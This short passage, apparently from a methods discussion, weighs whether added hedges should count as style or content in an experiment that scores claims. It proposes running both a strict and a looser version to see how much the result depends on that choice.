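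Hedges are harder to handle because adding one weakens the claim. A strict experiment would exclude added hedges, but it would then leave out something that makes careful sources sound careful. A looser experiment would allow them, but a higher score might then reflect a more defensible claim rather than a change in style. Running both would show how much the answer depends on whether hedges count as style or content.
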